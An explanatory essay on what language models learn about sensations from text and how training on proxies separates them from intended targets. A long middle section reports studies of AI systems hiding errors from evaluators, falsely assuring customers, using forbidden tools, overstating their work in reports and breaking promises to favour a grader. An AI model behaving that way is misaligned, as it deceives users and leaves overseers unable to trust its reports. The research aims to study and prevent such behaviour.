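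An ordinary emotion-recognition test can't show whether a model uses tone, because angry people often use angry words. Suppose each speaker is in one of two moods, and the words reveal which one in 80% of the recordings. A model that ignores tone and guesses on the rest will be right 90% of the time.

A stricter test has each speaker say the same sentence in two tones. A model that relies on the words alone gives both recordings the same answer, so it gets one of each pair right and scores 50%. Recordings in which words and tone conflict, such as "Great, thanks" in an annoyed voice, can show which influences the answer more.

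If a model fails on such pairs, a probe can test whether its audio encoder distinguishes the tones. The probe needs controls for features such as loudness, which it might detect instead of anger. Even a well-controlled probe wouldn't show that the language model uses the tone.

Many agents receive no sound. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received nothing between one screenshot and the next. It couldn't watch the character walk or hear it bump into a tree, so it could detect an obstacle only by noticing in the next screenshot that the character hadn't moved.

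## What text alone teaches about colours, sounds and other sensations

A model that receives no sound may still have learned a great deal about sounds from text. It can explain that a cello has a warmer tone than a trumpet, but it can't hear which of the two is playing. Having a concept of a sensory property is a different ability from detecting that property in a particular case. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, point out that many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold much as sighted people do, though they can't tell a red tin from a blue one by looking. A light meter, by contrast, detects brightness without having any concept of it.

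Suppose a user asks a model to choose the warmer of two white paints, meaning the one that leans more towards red, orange or yellow and less towards blue. The user can give the model the paints' names, their colour codes or a photograph.

A model that has learned from text what colour butter and ice are will probably choose correctly among paints with names such as "Buttermilk" and "Glacier". Names such as "Whisper" and "Sunday" don't help unless the model remembers the manufacturer's colour chart. If two companies sell different whites as "Whisper", an input that contains only the name doesn't specify which white is meant.

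Colour codes require less guesswork. A code such as #F5F0E6 consists of three two-digit base-16 numbers, for red, green and blue, each ranging from 0 to 255 in decimal.

| Code | Red | Green | Blue | Red minus blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #F5F0E6 | 245 | 240 | 230 | 15 |
| #EEF1F5 | 238 | 241 | 245 | −7 |

The first paint is the warmer. Subtracting blue from red is a crude test of warmth, but it works for whites like these. The answer is implicit in the codes, and a program without a camera can calculate it. (A language model also has to recover the digits from its tokens, as with a phone number.)

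A photograph shows the paint itself, but it also shows the light in the room, which can make a cool white look yellow.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more Chinese words. Applied to a language model, the argument runs:

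1. A symbol means something to a system only if the system can connect it with what it stands for.
2. Links to other symbols don't provide this connection, however many there are.
3. A model trained only on text has nothing but links between symbols.

The model's words would then mean something to its users but nothing to the model.

In Harnad's account, only a base of elementary words needs a direct link to the senses, and other words can be learned from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognise one at first sight. Colour words probably belong to the base. "Buttermilk" can be explained as a pale yellow, but "yellow" is hard to explain to someone who has never seen it.

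The second premise is questionable. Links between words aren't arbitrary, because most writers could see and hear, so the links may preserve part of the structure of what they perceived. *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT about meaning, maintains, however, that these models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. It suggests that constraints inherent in human language at large scale explain why they do so well without it.

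### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, illustrate the problem with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place, and it manages small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

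The argument behind the story also has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between a piece of language and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends.
2. Training text contains only the language.
3. A system can't learn a relation from one side of it.

It would follow that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

The third premise is too strong. One side of a relation can reveal a lot about the other if the two vary together. People looking at a yellow wall are more likely to write "sunny" than "icy", so patterns in their words reflect patterns in the colours. Only linguistically equivalent states, which never lead to any difference in text, leave no such trace.

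The octopus has also overheard only two people, while a language model's training text includes survival guides and many accounts of encounters with bears, and current models can give sensible advice about them. But however much the octopus had overheard before, it couldn't know which sticks were on the beach that day unless the islander described them. The story therefore supports a claim about limits on detection much better than one about limits on concepts.

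### Whether thought requires senses

The philosopher David Chalmers examines a broader version of the argument. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states it in two premises:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.

Chalmers considers the argument that language models lack genuine thought because they have no senses and thought requires senses. He notes that the first premise may be false, because text is an input from outside and receiving it counts as a sense on some definitions. His main objection is to the second premise. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything or form mental images, but that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes what is conceivable to be possible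 unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

Chalmers finds the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience plausible for "red" but not for "two". He responds similarly to theories that tie thinking to the body, action or surroundings, each of which is plausible for some thoughts but much less so for all.

Philosophers dispute whether everything conceivable is possible, and Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument. He claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

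He concedes that a thinker whose only input is language couldn't fully master the concept "red". It could still use the word knowledgeably by relying on other speakers, and it could know how red relates to other colours. Choosing between the paints "Buttermilk" and "Glacier" requires only this relational knowledge, so a model can choose correctly whether or not yellow looks like anything to it.

How much relational knowledge text supplies is an empirical question. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes looking for measurable differences between models trained on text alone and models with some sensory training.

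### Similarity judgments

Text preserves some of the relationships people perceive between colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared the positions of colour words inside text-trained models with a map of how people perceive colours. The two partly matched, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Even simple counts of which words occur together partly matched the map. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) also found associations between colours and adjectives in word statistics.

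In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three GPT models to judge how similar two stimuli are. Each prompt described the task, gave three example pairs with human ratings, and then gave a new pair to rate. They averaged ten ratings per pair and compared the averages with human data. The table shows the best correlation any model reached.

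| Stimuli | Best correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colours | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Tastes | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

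The models in this study received text, not sounds or images. The 14 colours were given as codes like those for the two paints, so the input already specified them physically. The 0.89 for colours shows that a model could interpret such a code roughly as people see the colour, which the paint task requires when the user supplies codes.

GPT-4 interpreted colour codes imperfectly. When Marjieh and colleagues gave it the codes for 330 standard colours and had it choose a name for each, it picked "turquoise" for 46 of them, compared with 15 for English speakers. Given the same codes, it also divided the blues and purples differently in Russian and in English, as speakers of the two languages do. The names therefore depended on what the model had learned about each language as well as on the codes.

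GPT-4's training included images, but its lead over the other two models was no larger for colours (0.15) than for pitch (0.16). Marjieh and colleagues conclude that better training on text probably explains the improvement.

### Ratings of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports less favourable results for learning from text. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on six senses, movements of five body parts, and seven other qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked what humans experience instead of what "you" experience.

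For each quality, Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with an individual person with how well two people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensory qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, they found no evidence that the model did worse. All six of these results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

They suggest that training on images improved the models. GPT-4 improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 most clearly for qualities that people's ratings link to vision. The strength of this link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. However, the models in each pair differed in much more than their training on images, and the text-only DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4.

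Newer models' ratings of how words relate to the senses now largely match people's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities. One instruction asked how far the model agreed with "I relate this word with human emotion", and the others replaced emotion with colour, taste or smell, sound, and so on. The table shows how closely some of the models' ratings correlated with people's.

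| Model | Takes images | Five sensory qualities | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | No | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Yes | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The text-only Qwen3 8B did far better on the sensory qualities than the model of the same size that takes images. Text alone can therefore teach a model which words people connect with colours, tastes and sounds, and adding images doesn't guarantee that it will learn this better. Even large models were still weak on movement. Xu and colleagues had found the same, and suggest that people describe their movements less often than what they see, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

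Some of the low scores may reflect trouble with the rating task rather than missing knowledge. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of English words. Before this training, the model's ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight were unrelated to human ratings (a correlation of −0.08), although the model takes images. After it, the model's agreement with people on which words have similar sensory and motor profiles rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.58. A few thousand ratings can't describe the whole vocabulary of two languages, so they probably taught the model mainly to express what it had already learned.

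A model may also leave this knowledge out when nobody asks for it. In another experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, the models listed four associations for each of a set of abstract nouns, such as "sympathy" (the example answer was "hug, friends, joy, sun"). The models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned feelings less. For the 93 nouns in both tasks, the models' agreement with people was 78% of the maximum the human data allowed when rating the words, but only 32% when listing associations. A model can answer questions well without having human associations, but a user who wants a description of how a room feels may have to ask for the sensations explicitly.

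### A cue to see or hear

Explicitly asking a model to imagine a sight or sound also changes its internal activity. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures or recordings. The prompt told the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, told it to imagine hearing it, or gave neither instruction. The model then wrote a continuation, usually of 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal activity over that text.

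They compared the result with a vision model that received the pictures and an audio model that received the recordings. For each item i, they found its k nearest neighbours in the language model, N(i), and in the sensory model, N′(i), and calculated the average overlap:

alignment = average over all items of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two models share three neighbours for every item, the alignment is 0.3.

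In the largest model, the cue to see raised its alignment with the vision model and lowered its alignment with the audio model. The cue to hear did the opposite. One caption read only "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the model wrote about the dish's origin, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes.

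The effect depended on what the model wrote. Adding the cue without letting the model continue the caption lowered the alignment, as did replacing the sensory words in the continuation with neutral ones. Adding random visual words to the captions also lowered it, so the details had to suit the scene to be useful.

"Perceive" in the title is misleading, because the model received no picture. It added details typical of the dish, which helped because most pictures of the dish show them. If the cook had left out the omelette, the model would still have described one. The practical benefit was small. When another Qwen3 model answered questions about images from captions alone, a cue to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

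### Whether text and image models converge

Huh and co-authors proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if some learn from text and others from images. They think the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the world, and they call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, a good enough text model might represent the relations between colours much as a vision model does.

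In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Longer embeddings score higher by chance. Models with more layers also provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the pair with the highest score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 such pairs.

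Gröger and colleagues estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer belong to their pictures, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold τ that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. If s is the real score and 1 the maximum, the corrected score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score of 0.30 becomes 0.22 if τ is 0.10, but only 0.07 if τ is 0.25.

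They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, a standard measure of how well the overall arrangements match had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models thus match vision models more closely in which items are near each other, but not in how far apart the items are.

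The objection hardly affects the experiment with cues to see and hear. Wang and colleagues compared the same model with and without a cue, so model size couldn't explain the difference. They also measured the overlap of nearest neighbours, which would be only about 1% by chance for 1,024 items and k = 10.

Agreement about neighbours is of limited help with the paints. It could place "Buttermilk" near "cream" and "Glacier" near "ice", but the two whites may also be neighbours of each other, and choosing between them then depends on a small difference. A text model may represent that difference, but the evidence for convergence doesn't show that it does.

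*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that similarity measures alone can't determine what a representation is about. For example, if colours were evenly spaced around a circle, turning the circle would move every colour but leave the distances between them unchanged. Two models could then have the same distances between colours but place red at different points. Real colour perception is less regular, which removes some of the ambiguity, but a match between two arrangements still doesn't connect either of them to the paint on a particular wall.

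### What only a sensor can supply

A camera provides that connection, but its picture mixes the colour of the paint with the colour of the light. In a simplified account, a pixel's value is the strength of the light multiplied by the share the paint reflects, calculated separately for red and blue.

| Wall | Light (red, blue) | Share reflected (red, blue) | Pixel (red, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm white in neutral daylight | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.60 |
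| Neutral white under a yellowish lamp | 1.00, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.60 |

The two close-ups are identical, so they don't show how warm the paint's colour is. If the picture also shows a sheet of plain white paper under the same light, the model can estimate the colour of the light and correct for it. A photograph of both paints side by side works even better, because the same light falls on both and its effect cancels out when the model compares their ratios of red to blue.

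People make such allowances without noticing, an ability psychologists call perceptual constancy. Models that take images have it to differing degrees. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025) ran 236 experiments on colour, size and shape constancy with 155 models, and found that performance varied considerably between the three kinds of constancy.

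A sensor has to measure the colour of a particular wall or the pitch of a particular string, but it can be separate from the model, and its reading can reach the model as text. If a paint shop measures a wall with a colour meter and types the resulting code into the prompt, a text-only model can use the code to compare the wall with another paint. A model that can't hear a piano can tell that a string is flat if a tuning device reports 437 hertz for a note that should be 440.

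Without a measurement, a model can still guess a paint's colour from its name. Most paints called "Buttermilk" are probably warm, so a model that assumes this will usually be right. It will be wrong about a mislabelled tin, and more training on text can't correct that, because the label is the same whatever paint is inside. A colour meter reading would reveal the mistake, but not whether a user who asks for a "warm" white wants a hint of yellow or of pink. For that, the model has to rely on what it has learned from text about how people use the word, or ask the user.

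## What a model pursues when the intended feature is hidden

A model that picks the warmer paint by its name relies on a proxy, a visible feature that stands in for the one the user cares about. A proxy becomes less reliable once training rewards it or a program searches for it, because both also favour cases where the proxy appears without the feature it stands for.

### How selection separates a proxy from its target

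Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' technical questions. The company wants their problems solved, but the model and the program that scores it receive data only on whether the customer closed the case, which doesn't show whether the problem was solved.

Training starts with 100 replies. In 95 of them, the model tries to fix the customer's problem. It succeeds in 57, and those customers close their cases, while the other 38 leave theirs open. In the remaining five, the model says the problem will go away within a week. All five customers close their cases, but none of the problems goes away.

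The proxy agrees with the target in 95 of the 100 cases. But an attempted repair closes the case 60% of the time, and a false reassurance always does. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of reply by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After n rounds, the share of false reassurances is

5 / (5 + 95 × 0.6ⁿ)

| Rounds of training | False reassurances | Cases closed | Problems solved |
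|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 62% | 57% |
| 5 | 40% | 76% | 36% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 6% |

Real training adjusts a network's weights and is less tidy, but it pushes in the same direction. The 95% agreement held for the model's initial replies, and training changed those replies.

Selection can have this effect without further training. If a trained model drafts 20 replies and a program sends the one most likely to close the case, the program will send a false reassurance whenever the drafts include one. If each draft has a one in 20 chance of being a false reassurance, the probability that at least one of them is comes to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

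In this example the target was hidden from everyone. In practice it may be hidden only from the model, or only from the evaluator (the person or program that judges the model's work). A model can also learn a proxy when the target is visible to both.

| Why the model learns a proxy | Does the model's input show the target? | Can the evaluator see it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't see the target | No | Yes | A caller's tone, missing from the transcript |
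| The evaluator can't see the target | Yes | No | A product's faults, known to a sales chatbot but not to the customer rating it |
| Training never separates target and proxy | Yes | Yes | A coin that is always at the end of the level |

### When the model can't see the target

Suppose evaluators listen to recorded calls and reward a model for transferring upset callers, but the model receives only transcripts. It may learn to transfer callers who swear. The evaluators are rewarding the right thing, but they can't teach the model to treat two callers differently if their transcripts are identical.

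The same limit can affect a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's preferences and then scores another model's behaviour. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that a reward model that looks only at the latest observation can't separate two histories that end alike but deserve different rewards. They propose scoring an action a by its average reward over the possible hidden states s:

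r(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s given the whole history. Suppose handing over an upset caller is worth 1 and handing over a calm one is worth −1. If a caller who says "OK" after three complaints is 80% likely to be upset, the expected value of a handover is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a caller who says "OK" at once is 5% likely to be upset, it is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. A reward model that receives only the "OK" has to give both handovers the same score.

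The probabilities have to come from an estimated model of how callers behave. Zolnouri and Cayci show that errors in that estimate carry over into the learned rewards, and collecting more human comparisons doesn't remove those errors.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which the evaluator's view was the problem. OpenAI and DeepMind had developed a way to train agents without writing a formula for the goal. A person watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A program then looked for a reward function that explained the choices, and the agent trained on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took the person less than an hour.

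Another robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. The person evaluating the robot couldn't judge depth from that angle, so a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

The robot could have learned this behaviour without any idea that a person was watching, although OpenAI describes it as tricking the evaluators. If some of its early movements happened to look like grasping and the person preferred those clips, training would make similar movements more common.

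### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the backflip and later a standard part of training chatbots. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world, but the evaluator sees only part of it.

Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and O(s) what the evaluator observes of it. From this observation the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might have happened. The value the evaluator assigns is then

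G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The difference between G_obs and G is the overestimation error, E⁺, when G_obs is higher and the underestimation error, E⁻, when it is lower. For a policy, J is the average of G, and J_obs is the average of G_obs. RLHF that ignores the evaluator's partial view trains the agent to maximise J_obs, which measures how good its behaviour looks.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

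- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better (a higher J_obs).
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse (a lower J).

If the best-looking policy and the truly best policy differ in both true performance (J) and apparent performance (J_obs), the best-looking one provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error (E⁺) minus the average underestimation error (E⁻). The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a larger average overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimation error,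 which is overjustification, or both.

In one example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, so an empty log means either that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried to install anything.

Suppose installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if the error is hidden, because the user then won't know that something needs repair. Not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure values that log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

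| Assistant's policy | True average value (J) | Average value to the evaluator (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0 | 2.4 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these numbers, hiding errors is worthwhile unless the evaluator believes that more than five in six empty logs hide a failure.

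Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose a second program always installs successfully and leaves no message, an outcome worth 4. The assistant can instead prove its success with a long log that nobody wants to read, which lowers the value to 3. An evaluator who sees no message, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to have installed the program or done nothing, values the result at 2. The assistant therefore learns to write the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

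Giving the agent more input wouldn't help in either example, because it already sees everything. An alternative is to correct for the evaluator's partial view. Lang and colleagues tried this by giving the learning program the evaluator's exact beliefs in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed. The agent found the best policy in three of them, though they consider one of those successes luck.

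The correction can fail because the evaluator's choices don't always contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the choices can't show how much worse hiding is in that case. Real beliefs are also hard to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies them to a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present, but notes that nobody has a complete list of the features people use.

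### Recent cases of partial sight

In Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), a chatbot advised shoppers on three products. It received a table of the products' true features, which the shoppers couldn't see. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

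When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, shoppers' satisfaction rose, but their average true score fell below zero, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. When evaluators learned how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation, satisfaction and the true score both rose.

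The chatbots were small Llama models, and a larger Llama model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes in training. Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots with real people, who got better results from the one trained with hindsight.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on whether answers were correct. Training on correctness raised people's approval only slightly or lowered it, and raised their acceptance of wrong answers much less than the imperfect reward did. This suggests that the tendency to persuade evaluators came largely from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

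An evaluator's view can also be partial because it sees only the model's result and not how the model got it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a search task and a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. Before training, the models used the tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After training that rewarded only the final answer, they used it on nearly all questions.

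According to the paper, this training pushed deception to nearly 100% on every task, but its results for a role-playing task range from 31% to 93%, and two of the three models deceived less on that task than before training. The search task provides much clearer evidence. When Li and colleagues trained a second model to examine the full record and penalised the deception it found, use of the tool fell to zero, and the models answered more questions correctly without it than they had before any training.

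Many evaluators are now AI models, and they have blind spots too. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes it without saving. Every screenshot looks right, and only a check of the saved file reveals the failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. A judge that read only the reports would therefore tend to overestimate the agents.

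Judges can also underestimate success. In *RUIBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged robot tasks from the last camera images. It confirmed more than 95% of the true successes on 23 tasks whose outcomes were visible in those images. But it rejected many true successes on six other tasks, such as playing a tune, which leaves little visible in a final image.

A judge may also see too little of what happens after an action. In an example from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an agent had to heat a mug. A judge that saw only the events up to each action scored opening the microwave at 0.20 and putting the mug down too early at 0.79. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76 when the whole sequence was visible.

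### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's input was the pixels of the screen, which included the coin, and only the coin earned a reward. During training, though, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

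The network also estimated future reward, and its estimate was much higher near the end of a level. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The researchers didn't use a probe to test whether the network represented the coin, so they can't say whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it but didn't use it.

"Run to the end" is only one description of what the agent learned. The network's estimate of future reward was highest when the character stood against the final wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that estimates reward and the part that chooses actions had thus learned different proxies, which had always coincided in training.

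The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent running through a level often hits the coin by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could be because the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent behaved much better when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins, which showed it cases where the proxy and the target differ. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels.

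The goal a model learns also depends on how training weighs rare cases. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000, an agent that always misses it there loses only 0.1% of its average reward. But its regret in that level, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, is as large as it can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent trained to nearly maximise average reward can still learn the wrong goal, while one trained to nearly minimise its worst regret can't. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to learning the wrong goal, though they didn't always find the policy the proof describes.

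The training reward helps to distinguish this failure from the robot hand's. The hand earned a high reward for only appearing to grasp, so the reward had to change. The CoinRun agent earned a low reward when it ran past the coin, so the reward was right and the training levels had to change.

### When the model knows both targets

A model may also know what its users want and still pursue what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the two agree, the model's behaviour can't show which one it is following. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by giving models false beliefs.

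In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. Changing only the belief about the grader wouldn't have shown this, because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

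Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, the results changed much less from version to version. This counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

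Another test put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
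| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

In one published example, the late version recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke it. A clearer view of what the leadership wanted wouldn't have helped, because the model already knew this and acted on the grader's supposed preference instead. The researchers chose this example for illustration, and in another one the model recalled only what the grader wanted. They also found that models recalled the documents poorly in some tests, so the model didn't always have both preferences in mind when it favoured the grader.

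The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was uncertain on some of them. But if a model does follow its grader, every gap in the information its grader receives affects what the model pursues.

### Goals about the world

In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people mostly care about things they can't observe directly. We want our friends to be happy, but we see only their faces, and a smile may be forced. Happiness is what statisticians call a latent variable, something we infer from what we observe. We want our friends to actually be happy, even if we could never tell whether they were.

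Suppose an AI learns what people value by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. People will rank a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but they may not notice a massacre that the pictures leave out. The AI could then make the same mistake as a model that learns to hide an error from a log, and conclude that people mainly object to massacres that appear in the news.

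If we define a goal over inputs, anything that produces the right inputs achieves it. "Make the camera show a hand around the object" is such a goal, and the robot met it. A second camera would have ruled out that trick, but the goal would still be about pictures. To define the goal over the world instead, we need a way to identify the object and the grasp in whatever terms the AI uses to represent the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because our concepts seem to point at things in the world, but it is hard to say exactly which things.

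Some concepts may not refer to anything real. A person might want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about that. By contrast, Wentworth expects that even an alien could recognise what we mean by "tree", because trees share a pattern that helps predict what other trees will be like.

Despite his argument, input-based goals work well when it is hard to produce the right inputs without achieving the real goal. If a program opens the saved spreadsheet and checks the formula, it is hard for a model to pass without saving the right formula. If the check is a screenshot taken before the file closes, the model can easily pass without saving anything. Reliable checks like the first are much harder to find for goals like a caller's satisfaction.

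Language models also have many human concepts already, because they learn from what people write. A model that can explain the difference between a solved problem and a closed case has much of what it needs to aim at solving problems. But training has to reward it for solving them, and if the evaluator sees only whether a case was closed, the same replies earn the reward whether or not the model understands the difference.

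## What changes when the input is changed

Developers can change a model's input as well as what its training rewards, and changing the input can show why the model failed. For example, if a model still miscounts the r's in "strawberry" when it receives ten separate letters, tokenization can't be the whole cause. Ideally, only the tokens would change, as in the test Boman proposed. But most experiments also change the model's training or design, so a better score can have several explanations.

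### Feeding single characters to a trained model

The cleanest test changes how text is split for a model that is already trained. The model's vocabulary includes single letters along with longer pieces, so a program can skip the usual merges and send "cat" as c, a and t. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three models this way on 20 benchmarks, with no further training. It also tested random splits into smaller tokens than usual. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

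| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

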